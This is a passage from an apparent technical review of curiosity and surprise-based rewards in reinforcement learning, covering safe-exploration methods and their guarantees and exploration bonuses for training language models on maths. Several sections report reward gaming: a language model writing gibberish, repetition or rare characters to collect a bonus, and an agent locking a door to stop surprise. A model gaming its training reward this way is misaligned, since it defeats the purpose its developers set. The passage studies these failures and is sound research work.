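An agent that avoids surprise can also fail by doing nothing. Researchers call this the dark room problem, because such an agent would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compared surprise-minimising and surprise-maximising agents across several environments. In a maze where only the agent moved, the surprise-minimiser learned to stand still, while the surprise-maximiser explored and reached the goal. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the surprise-minimiser scored zero.

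The results reversed on a map full of randomly moving butterflies. Catching a butterfly reduced movement on the map, so the surprise-minimiser learned to catch them, while the surprise-maximiser learned to avoid them. Which reward led to useful behaviour depended on whether the environment started out quiet or disorderly.

*SMiRL* shows a similar limitation in a task where enemies chase the agent through a building. The building has a safe room behind doors whose positions change every episode. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later. Adding ICM's reward also helped the robot stay on the treadmill longer. SMiRL's reward can be combined with a novelty bonus because SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, while ICM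 and RND compare new experience with everything the agent has seen. A novelty bonus can therefore make an agent safer if the agent has to explore to find a safe place.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) describes two policies that take turns controlling one agent, one trained to create surprise and the other to reduce it. The agent starts in a noisy room connected to a dark one by an open door. The surprise-reducing policy first learned to go to the dark room. Later it also learned to close the door, locking the agent in, which made it harder for the other policy to create surprise on its next turn. An agent that avoids surprise may therefore also restrict what can happen later.

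Hugessen and colleagues try to get the benefits of both rewards by letting the agent choose between them at the start of each episode. They judge each choice by

feedback = |entropy of the agent's states − entropy under random play| / entropy under random play

A large difference in either direction suggests that the agent can control how orderly its surroundings are. The adaptive agent maximised surprise in the maze and minimised it in Tetris, and did at least about as well in both as an agent trained on the task reward. But an agent can also use this control in ways that don't help with the task. On a map crowded with butterflies, where even a random agent catches many, the adaptive agent avoided them because that made a bigger difference than catching them.

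The feedback doesn't measure safety. Suppose random movement on a cliff gives an entropy of 10, bracing lowers it to 8 and jumping raises it to 13. The feedback is then 0.2 for bracing and 0.3 for jumping, so the method would favour jumping.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses unfamiliarity as a warning in a narrower setting. A language model writes several answers, and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. Because the program can overrate strange answers, the method subtracts a penalty based on an RND-style prediction error from each answer's score. The results suggest that this can work for language models, although researchers have disputed how reliably such errors detect unfamiliar inputs. The dark room is less of a problem here because the system always has to return one of the answers.

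### Counting deaths

Few published studies count harmful outcomes for agents with a curiosity bonus. The clearest recent one is *From Curiosity to Competence* (July 2025), which uses a grid with walls, lava that ends the episode, and ice on which the agent slips at random. To leave its starting corner, the agent has to pass through a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

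The study compares three rewards: novelty, information gain and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over its next state. On firm ground, the agent's three actions (moving forward, turning left and turning right) reliably lead to three different states, so its empowerment is log 3, or about 1.10. If the agent slipped in a way that didn't depend on its action, its empowerment would be zero.

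Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the agent that sought information gain explored the most but often died. It kept trying to predict its movements on the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died, much like an agent in a dark room. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the agent that sought information gain alone. A second version, which learned its own representation of the grid from images, benefited less from combining the rewards.

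This experiment links attraction to noise with attraction to danger. In theory, information gain on the ice should fade once the agent has learned the odds of slipping. The study finds that in practice the measure often counts randomness as something left to learn. That mistake can be fatal when the source of randomness is next to a hazard.

The experiment didn't include an agent that sought raw prediction error, so it doesn't show whether such an agent would have died more often than the one seeking information gain. Discoveries per death is also a questionable measure of safety, because an agent can make up for any number of deaths by discovering enough new territory. That may be acceptable in a grid where the agent can start again, but not where even one death is too many.

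*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a related problem in which an agent can inspect an alarm or leave its display active. Each observation carries one of four labels, and the agent's bonus for seeing a label is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how many times it has seen that label before. After an inspection, nearly all later observations carry the same label, whereas an active display keeps producing others. The bonuses for 64 observations would add up to about 14.6 if all of them carried one label, and about 26.7 if they were spread evenly over the four. The paper proves that over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

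## Exploring under a safety constraint: methods, guarantees and tests

A large enough curiosity bonus can outweigh a penalty for harm when both are part of the reward. Safe exploration instead means keeping harm within a separate limit during learning, when the agent's world model is least reliable.

### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost for each step and a limit d:

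maximise the expected total reward of an episode, subject to: expected total cost of an episode ≤ d

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot travelling to a destination. Its reward could be the negative distance to the destination, and its cost 1 for every collision with an obstacle. An error-seeking agent fits the same scheme, with the error or disagreement of its world model as the reward. The limit on collisions stays the same whatever the reward is.

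The limit applies to the average over episodes. With d = 25, a policy may cause 50 collisions in half of its episodes if it causes none in the other half. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also studies a stricter version in which the cost must stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1.

Both versions add the remaining budget to the agent's state. Suppose two robots reach the same spot, one having used 5 of its 25 units and the other 20. A shortcut that uses 15 units is acceptable for the first robot but not for the second. A policy that receives only the robot's position as input has to treat them alike.

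### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price:

new λ = max{0, λ + η · (measured cost − d)}

An invented example shows why this can satisfy the limit only after many violations. A vacuum robot can take a shortcut through a room full of glassware, at a cost of 100 per episode, or a detour at a cost of 10. The shortcut earns 30 more reward, and the limit d is 25 per episode. Since the shortcut's cost is 90 higher, the robot gives it up only when λ exceeds 30/90, or about 0.33. With λ starting at 0 and η = 0.001, each batch on the shortcut raises λ by 0.075, so the robot takes the shortcut for five batches. With ten episodes per batch, the total cost is 5,000, four times what the limit allows for 50 episodes.

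The robot also leaves the detour, because the measured cost there is below the limit and λ falls by 0.015 per batch. After three batches, the shortcut again has the higher reward once the penalty is subtracted. From then on, a robot that always takes the better route at the current λ spends one batch in six on the shortcut. Its average cost is (100 + 5 · 10)/6 = 25, exactly the limit, but every sixth batch has a cost four times the limit.

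Sootla and colleagues describe a refinement called PID-Lagrangian. The ordinary rule adds up past excesses, while the refined rule also responds to the size of the present excess and how quickly it is changing. This can keep the penalty weight steadier, but the rule still adjusts to the shortcut only after the robot has caused harm.

None of this depends on curiosity. But if the extra 30 units of reward come from prediction errors, that reward shrinks as the world model improves and may reappear in another room, so the penalty needed to keep the robot safe keeps changing.

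*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) notes the same weakness in SAC-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with an algorithm that favours varied actions. SAC-Lagrangian finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

### Safety filters and learned critics

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and, if necessary, changes it before the machine carries it out. According to As and colleagues, designers can easily add a filter to an existing learning algorithm. But the changed actions may lead to arbitrarily poor exploration, so the agent has no guarantee of ever finding a good policy.

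A filter needs information about danger from the start. To keep a vacuum robot off the stairs, it needs the location of the edge and the distance the robot rolls after braking. Yang and colleagues describe a related device called a shield, which uses such information to identify unsafe actions in advance and block them.

Error-seeking probably makes the filter's job harder. Because the filter keeps the robot from learning what lies beyond the edge, the robot's world model stays poor there, and the robot may keep proposing to go there. It then tries any gap in the filter more often than a robot that prefers the middle of the room would.

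A learned safety critic needs less knowledge of the dynamics but more data. It is a network that estimates

Q(s, a) = expected total cost after taking action a in state s

and the agent can avoid actions with a high estimate. As and colleagues report that critics have given strong results, including safe policies on real hardware. But a critic has to learn the cost of a fall from recorded falls or from something similar, and if nobody supplies such data, the agent has to produce them. In unfamiliar states, where an error-seeking agent expects the most reward, the critic has the least data.

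One remedy is to make the critic deliberately pessimistic. Sootla and colleagues mention a method that does this and repeatedly draws possible actions, rejecting them until it finds a safer one.

### How ActSafe enlarges the safe set

As and colleagues' algorithm, ActSafe, uses the world model's uncertainty both to attract the agent and to hold it back. They assume that

next state = f(state, action) + noise

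where the agent doesn't know f. In each episode, ActSafe does the following.

1. It fits a model to all the data so far. For each state and action, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f stays within β · σ of μ everywhere and in every episode. Any function within these bounds is a plausible model of the world.
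2. It calculates the expected cost of a policy under the least favourable plausible model.
3. It uses these worst-case costs to decide which policies belong to the safe set, the policies that its present knowledge shows to keep cost within d.
4. It searches the safe set for the policy whose trajectory has the largest total uncertainty σ, carries out that policy for one episode, and adds the data.

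After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops seeking uncertainty and maximises the task reward within the safe set.

In a simplified example with d = 4, an agent chooses among three policies. Policy A is a familiar routine.

| Policy | Estimated cost | Worst case | Left to learn | In the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ± 0.2 | 1.2 | Little | Yes |
| B | 3 ± 2 | 5 | Most | No |
| C | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 3.8 | Some | Yes |

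An agent that seeks uncertainty without a constraint picks B, and so does one that compares only the middle estimate with the limit, because 3 is less than 4. ActSafe has to try C first, although C's cost is probably higher than B's. If C leads through some of the same situations as B, the agent also learns about B from the new data. Once B's range narrows to 3 ± 0.8, its worst case is 3.8, which is below the limit, so ActSafe can try B.

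The data could also have moved B's range to 4.5 ± 0.4, and B would rightly have stayed excluded. If C and B had nothing in common, the agent would learn nothing about B by trying C, and B would stay excluded even if it was safe.

Seeking uncertainty enlarges what the agent knows to be safe. An agent that pursued only the task reward might repeat A indefinitely and never learn whether B is acceptable. As and colleagues add the intrinsic reward for this reason, since the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set.

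The argument depends on σ measuring reducible error. Under the same constraint, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error would be just as safe, but it would still have the noisy-TV problem and could spend every episode in front of a random screen in the safe area. Data from the screen wouldn't narrow the cost range of any policy that leads elsewhere, so the safe set would stop growing.

### What the guarantee assumes

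The proof that ActSafe stays safe relies on these assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe.
- Small changes in state or action lead to limited changes in the next state and in the cost.
- The function f is smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model, with a known bound on its complexity. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value from similar past examples and becomes less certain as the examples become less similar.
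- The noise follows a bell curve and doesn't depend on the state.
- The agent knows the cost function and has to learn only the dynamics.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The central step of the proof is that if the true f is among the plausible models, the true cost of a policy cannot exceed its worst-case cost.

By the same theorem, after enough episodes, the reward of ActSafe's policy is within ε of the reward of the best policy in the reachable safe set. This set contains the policies that H rounds of expansion could add if the agent knew the dynamics to within ε. A better safe policy may exist outside the set if the agent could learn about it only by using policies it can't show to be safe.

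The theoretical version of ActSafe admits a new policy only if it resembles one already in the safe set:

worst-case cost of the known policy + allowance for behaving differently ≤ d

This rule is very strict for long episodes. If each step can cost at most 1, the larger part of the allowance is roughly T² · x when x is small, where T is the number of steps and x bounds how far the different actions can shift the next state, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With 1,000 steps and 10 units of budget to spare, x has to be below 0.00001. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement with continuous states and actions.

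The number of episodes the theorem requires also contains the factor T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. Doubling T multiplies this factor by 64, and at 1,000 steps T⁶ is 10¹⁸. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not give a realistic estimate of how long it takes.

The practical version allows any policy whose worst-case cost is at most d, which is the rule in the example with A, B and C. The resulting set isn't always a subset of the theoretical one, although As and colleagues describe it as one. A policy can pass this test without resembling any known safe policy. The safety argument still holds, because it requires only that the true f is among the plausible models.

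The theoretical version always keeps the initial safe policies, but the practical rule may reject them. If the model is highly uncertain, even a harmless policy has a high worst-case cost, so the agent may find no policy that the rule allows.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural-network world models. It no longer searches for the least favourable model but adds a penalty for disagreement:

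cautious cost of a step = cost + κ · disagreement

The same disagreement is the agent's reward while it explores. Ignoring discounting, an agent that meets the constraint can collect at most d/κ of this reward per episode, because costs are never negative. With d = 25 and κ = 10, the limit is 2.5. The constraint therefore also limits how much unfamiliarity the agent can seek in an episode, even when it is harmless.

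In their experiments, As and colleagues choose κ by trial, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety. They solve the constrained problem with a log-barrier method, in which a penalty grows without bound as the estimated cost approaches the limit. The Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The barrier method has its own guarantee, but that guarantee requires unbiased estimates of rewards and costs, which they say they cannot formally ensure.

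### Tests of ActSafe

The experiment closest to the theory used a Gaussian process and a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing upright without exceeding an angular speed of 6. ActSafe stayed within this limit during all ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the model's average predictions exceeded it, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that seeks model uncertainty without any constraint.

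Both ActSafe and OPAX sought reducible error and covered much of the pendulum's range, but only ActSafe stayed within the boundary. As a result, its final reward was lower than that of the other two methods.

The tests with camera images used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 on the safety penalty, and training took five million steps. In these tests, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with three other constrained methods, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), using a simple simulated robot called Point and ten runs per task. ActSafe violated the limit much less than the others on every task but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

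These results exclude a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 full episodes) in which no method had to respect the limit. A neural network with random starting weights cannot keep an agent safe without some prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, who compare the warm-up to a supervised period in a controlled setting. The tests therefore show safe learning by an agent that has already had a chance to make mistakes.

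The cost figures are also averages over 50 episodes. If the robot spent all 1,000 steps of one episode in a hazard and caused no cost in the other 49, the average would be 20, within the limit.

Another experiment tested whether seeking uncertainty helps when task rewards are rare. On three such Safety-Gym tasks, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the task reward, and it violated the limit only once. Another task came from the RWRL benchmark, which adapts standard control problems to include difficulties of real machines. A cart had to swing up a pole while staying near the centre, with a cost limit of 100. Only ActSafe and a method that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward found useful policies, and ActSafe's were better.

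OPAX did not explore enough to solve the cart task in one million exploration steps, the number ActSafe used, but succeeded with 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX also spent time in the forbidden areas, while ActSafe had less ground to cover and reached the rewarding states sooner. A constraint can make curiosity more efficient when the solution lies within the limits. Caution can also make the result worse, as the lower reward on the pendulum shows.

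In another test, they kept the warm-up but replaced the log-barrier method with a Lagrangian one. This version exceeded the limit during learning, so the warm-up alone doesn't explain ActSafe's safety record.

They also trained the agent for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved it to another with different motors and floor friction, to mimic the move to a real robot. Without the pessimism and the barrier, the agent was sometimes unsafe after the switch. In another simulation, a humanoid had to walk through a field of poles, with a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for falling. ActSafe violated the constraint far less than OPAX and made comparable progress.

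Some methods that maintain a safe set have also worked on real systems. According to As and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimisation learned from few trials and stayed safe throughout, and in one study they cite, researchers used it to tune the controllers of legged robots. But it suits controllers with only a few parameters, whereas ActSafe's image-based policy has 750,000. ActSafe's own tests were all in simulation.

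### Violations at the start of learning

Other methods deal differently with the early period that ActSafe's warm-up leaves out. Yang and colleagues train a policy called the guide in a controlled environment, where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives no task reward, only a reward for the distance it moves at each step, and must learn to keep its cost within the limit.

A separate policy, the student, then learns the task in the target environment. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode and the guide takes over after the first safety cost. The student is also rewarded for imitating the guide, and this reward counts for more when the student is unsafe.

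Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the target environment if the available actions are the same, the limit is no stricter in the target environment, and the simplified description of the state preserves the expected costs. They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks with one to eight hazards, repeating each experiment ten times.

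Only this version and EGPO, a method that used an expert already trained on the target task, stayed within the limit throughout training. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it early in training when they learned from scratch, and they never became safe in the hardest task, where the hazards changed places in every episode. Starting them with a pretrained policy didn't solve the problem. EGPO's final policy wasn't safe without the expert, while Yang and colleagues' student could act without the guide.

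The results also show that a reward for exploration can be useful under a safety constraint. A guide rewarded for distance covered more ground than one encouraged only to vary its actions. Students could collect data safely with either guide, but they found good policies sooner with the wider-ranging one. This result supports exploration in general, because the guide was rewarded for distance rather than prediction error.

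The guide takes control only after something has gone wrong. That works if the first violation is a wheel crossing into a marked zone, but it is too late if the violation is a fall down the stairs.

Sootla and colleagues regard an initial burst of violations as inevitable without a controlled environment or a world model, because the agent has to visit unsafe regions to learn where they are. They noticed that the burst was smaller when the limit was lower, so their method, Simmer, starts with a strict limit and gradually relaxes it. In the Safety-Gym tests, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

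Combined with PID-Lagrangian, this schedule gave about the same reward as PID-Lagrangian alone, with generally lower costs during training. The stricter start made the burst smaller but didn't eliminate it. Learning also took more data because the agent learned a series of policies for different limits.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the opposite schedule in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. They argue that a strict limit at the start can trap the agent in a poor solution, such as a long detour around obstacles. An agent that first ignores the obstacles can find the direct route and learn to avoid collisions later.

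Their method credits a policy update for making unsafe transitions less likely, and this credit loosens the constraint. For each such transition, the credit is proportional to

α · (1 − β)/(1 − α) · predicted future cost

where β is 1 while the agent is within its budget and falls towards 0 when it overspends. The other factor, α, starts near 1 and shrinks during training. With β = 0.5, the multiplier in front of the predicted cost is 4.5 when α is 0.9, but only about 0.06 when α is 0.1.

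Xu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. In one, a drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. Early in training, the drone's reward and cost were both high and close to those of an algorithm without any constraint. The extra budget was much larger than the cost limit. Later the cost fell towards the limit. Across the four tasks, the final costs met the limit or came very close, and the rewards matched or exceeded those of the best of the other constrained methods.

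Sootla and colleagues use their schedule to try to reduce violations during learning, while Xu and colleagues accept violations in exchange for a better final policy. Drone crashes do little harm in a simulator. On a real drone, safe exploration in the sense used here would rule out this exchange, because early crashes count as much as later ones.

### Measuring harm during learning

Benchmarks often report the cost of the finished policy, which says nothing about what happened on the way. Some also report the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that this isn't enough either, since it treats many brief violations like one long one. They propose a measure based on consecutive unsafe steps. For each episode they calculate

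longest run of unsafe steps / length of the episode

and keep the highest value in each batch of episodes. They average the results over a stage of training, with an option to include only the worst batches.

The test used a simple two-dimensional world in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden disc. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps, each step inside the disc had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 5. The table gives results for the hardest version, averaged over three runs.

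| Algorithm | Cost rate in training | Longest run, first third of training | Longest run, last third | Cost of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Methods with names ending in "Lag" are Lagrangian, SAC-LB uses a log barrier, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worse episodes instead of the overall average. CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but late in training the longest runs take up half of an episode with WCSAC and a fifth with CPO. The real difference is probably larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, which gave CPO more chances of a high value.

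The finished policies give the opposite impression, since WCSAC's cost is almost zero while CPO's exceeds the limit. A method can therefore violate the limit for long periods during training and still end with a low cost.

The new measure can mislead as well. TRPO-Lag has the lowest value late in training because it learned to go straight through the forbidden area, which takes few steps. Eckel and colleagues found more generally that Lagrangian methods tend to ignore constraints that are hard to satisfy. They recommend reading the measure together with the cost curve. The measure also gives little weight to brief accidents, so a one-step fall scores lower than a long stay on a forbidden patch of carpet.

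Their other experiments used three simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps. Only three of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task ended with an average cost within the limit. CPO met the limit on two tasks and TRPO-Lag on one. SAC-Lag's average cost reached about 265 on the hopping-robot task. The agents received ordinary task rewards with no bonus for prediction error, so constrained learning can fail even when an agent isn't seeking out errors.

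### When harm has no cost, or no safe start exists

All these methods need someone to decide what counts as a cost. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every collision, knocking over a vase counts the same as brushing against a cushion. A policy that floods the flat below may still satisfy the constraint if nobody assigned a cost to spilled water.

Curiosity can make such an omission worse. The constraint excludes the hazards on the designer's list, so hazards missing from it may be among the most informative places the agent can still visit. ActSafe slows the agent's approach to them because it pessimistically treats all disagreement as potential cost. But as the agent becomes familiar with the spill, the disagreement falls and no cost keeps the agent away.

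A cost limit also fits irreversible harm badly. Suppose a fall destroys the robot and the designer gives it a cost of 100, with a limit of 4 per episode. If nothing else has a cost, the constraint allows a 4% chance of falling in each episode. Over 100 episodes, the robot would have a 98% chance of falling at least once:

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The designer would have to raise the cost of a fall to 400,000 to keep the chance of one below about 1% over 1,000 episodes. The number of episodes required by ActSafe's theorem depends on the fourth power of the largest possible cost, so a 4,000-fold increase can multiply that part of the requirement by more than 10¹⁴. A limit that applies with probability 1 removes the need to assign a cost to the fall, but the agent still has to know which actions could cause one. The theorem also assumes that the agent can start a new episode whenever one ends, which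 may not be possible after a fall.

The other requirement is a safe starting point. Guaranteed safety is unrealistic without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, who suggest obtaining the first safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. However, a simulator may differ from the real world in ways that affect safety, and demonstrations may not cover the situations a curious agent enters. An agent such as Mentee instead relies on a mentor while it learns.

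Standing still may be a good enough starting policy for a vacuum robot on a flat floor. It isn't good enough in an unstable environment, because a robot that does nothing at the edge of a cliff may slide off before collecting any data.

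## How far the concern applies to deployed agents

Most of the agents described so far ran in games or simulators, and their designers published the rewards. How far the same concerns apply to a deployed agent depends on whether it receives a reward for error or surprise, whether that reward applies during use or applied only in training, and whether the agent's actions can do harm. A language model that practises maths and a program that operates someone's phone may both be described as having "curiosity", but they can differ on all three points.

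### Why language models get exploration bonuses

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. To train a model on maths problems, developers can let it write several answers to each problem, have a program check them, and make the correct ones more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives every answer in a group a score:

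advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73, and the advantage of each wrong answer is about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

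*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO makes no progress where the model almost never produces a correct answer. The vacuum robot had the same difficulty before it first touched its dock. The paper also cites growing evidence that such training mainly amplifies what the original model could already do. This shows up in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. GRPO raises pass@k for small k, but for large k the trained model can do worse than the original because its attempts have become too similar. Researchers add exploration bonuses to keep the attempts varied.

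### A reward for improbable answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it considered improbable as it wrote them. For an answer of T tokens, the raw bonus is

B = −(1/T) · Σ log(probability the model gave to each token)

If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. It rises to 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and to 4.61 for 0.01. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The total reward is

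total reward = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α · B )

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets a cap on it, and ω is a weight that changes during training. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap because a model could otherwise earn reward by writing strange, low-quality text.

The following invented example uses r = 1 for a right answer, r = −1 for a wrong one, α = 0.3, κ = 4 and ω = 1, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.25.

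| Answer | Probability of each token | α · B | Total without the cap | Total with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Right and unusual | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.9 | 0.03 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.38 | −0.75 |

The cap keeps the reward for gibberish negative, when it would otherwise be positive, and stops even stranger gibberish from earning more. Among wrong answers, the familiar one gets the lowest reward, so the model is penalised most for being confidently wrong. Dai and colleagues prove that the training update works similarly, favouring unusual answers among the correct ones and penalising confident answers most among the incorrect ones.

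The cap prevents the bonus from changing the sign of the reward, but GRPO learns from differences between rewards within a group. Suppose a group contains three familiar wrong answers with rewards of −0.97 each and one piece of gibberish with a reward of −0.75. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gibberish has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer in the earlier group, so training makes the gibberish more likely. Reducing ω hardly helps, because the division cancels out the size of the bonus unless the bonus is almost zero.

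A designer can prevent this by discarding groups in which every answer is wrong, or by scoring wrong answers 0 instead of −1, which makes the cap |r|/κ zero for those answers. But the model then has no incentive to explore problems it can't yet solve.

*CDE* also contains a bonus based on disagreement, for use with PPO, another training algorithm. PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads, train each on its own random part of the data, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. The heads disagree about future reward, as the two value functions did in the hide-and-seek experiments. Their disagreement fell during training and was lower on training problems than on problems from other sources, as one would expect of reducible error. Dai and colleagues prove that, for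 a simplified class of environments, this bonus approximates one based on visit counts.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with four billion parameters, and four sets of maths problems.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| GRPO with a constant perplexity bonus | 48.2% |
| GRPO with a bonus that shrinks linearly | 48.7% |
| GRPO with a bonus that shrinks along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
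| GRPO with a strong bonus that later stops abruptly | 50.6% |
| PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO with 2 critic heads | 46.6% |
| PPO with 16 critic heads | 48.6% |

A bonus that never faded brought no average gain. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 39.0% on the 2024 exam and from 39.2% to 36.2% on the 2025 exam. The abrupt schedule raised the 2024 figure to 48.5%, but that exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is about two questions.

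Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared as training continued. The perplexity bonus, which rewards surprise, also preserved this difference, so a user could still take the model's confidence as a sign that an answer was right.

### Surprise at one's own text

The quantity B involves no observation of the outside world. A language model's perplexity depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens it chose, whereas the vacuum robot's error depended on what the door did when the robot nudged it.

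*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the next state from uncertainty about the reward. In a self-contained task such as a maths problem, the next state is always the present text plus the chosen token, so the model has a perfect world model from the start. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state would therefore never receive a bonus. The model can still be uncertain about the reward, since it doesn't know whether a line of reasoning will lead to a correct answer.

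A model's surprise at its own text can also persist when it has nothing left to learn. If a model picks evenly among ten equally good opening words, each has a probability of 0.1, and the surprise at whichever word it picks is about 2.3. For a single token, the average surprise equals the entropy of the model's choices. Burda and colleagues found the same relation for a perfect model's error on a random television, but here the randomness comes from the policy. An unlimited perplexity bonus therefore keeps rewarding the model for being unpredictable, which is why the cap and the shrinking weight matter.

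Seeking out prediction errors does no damage outside the training program if the model only writes answers to maths exercises. When the model can run commands or open web pages, the text of a command doesn't by itself determine what the command returns. The next state is then no longer known in advance, so the model can make wrong predictions about the world. Its actions can also change files, accounts or machines.

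### Counting unfamiliar states

Zhang and colleagues base their bonus on how often the model has been in similar states. Exact counts are useless for long texts because almost none occur twice. Dai and colleagues had tried grouping whole answers by a numerical summary of each, but most answers ended up in the same few groups. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a count at every token with a coin-flipping network.

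1. Each time the model reaches a state, the program flips 20 virtual coins and records heads as 1 and tails as −1.
2. A separate network looks at the state and tries to predict the flips. Since they are random, it can do no better than predict their average over past visits.
3. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, because heads and tails increasingly cancel.
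4. The network's squared output therefore estimates 1/n, and for states it has not seen it can generalise from similar ones.

The bonus for an answer combines these estimates. Zhang and colleagues explain that the program should add up the variances of the steps and then take the square root. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, this gives 10. Adding the square roots would give 100 and overstate the value of long answers. Their final formula also averages over the length of the answer.

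Even so, they had to filter the bonus. The program keeps only the highest values in an answer, drops isolated spikes, and removes rewards for content that doesn't help with the problem. Their examples of such content are meaningless repetition, needless blocks of code, and rare characters that the model writes only to collect the bonus. Such text can keep the bonus high, as random photographs did for RND. The last filter depends on the task, so a designer has to know beforehand what irrelevant text looks like.

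The MERCI method also limits the bonus at a different point from *CDE*, capping the increase in each answer's advantage after the answers in a group have been compared. With a limit of 50%, an advantage of 1 can rise to at most 1.5, and one of −1 can rise only to −0.5. If all the answers are wrong and share the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the bonus adds nothing. Gibberish can't gain an advantage over the other answers in such a group, but the bonus also offers no help there.

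On six sets of maths problems, adding MERCI to GRPO raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 40.5% to 42.2%, and adding it to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, raised it from 42.2% to 44.9%. With GRPO, MERCI also raised the share of problems solved in at least one of many attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and one other set, but that share fell slightly on the remaining three. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries. On databases unlike those in training, the original model solved 94.6% of the tasks within 16 attempts. After training with GRPO alone, it solved 82.9%. With MERCI's bonus added, it solved 85.6%, which recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

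### Novelty within a batch

Tuyls and colleagues measure how different an answer is from others in the model's internal representation. Their method, RepExp, averages the model's internal activations over an answer to obtain a list of numbers h. The bonus is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over all the answers in the group

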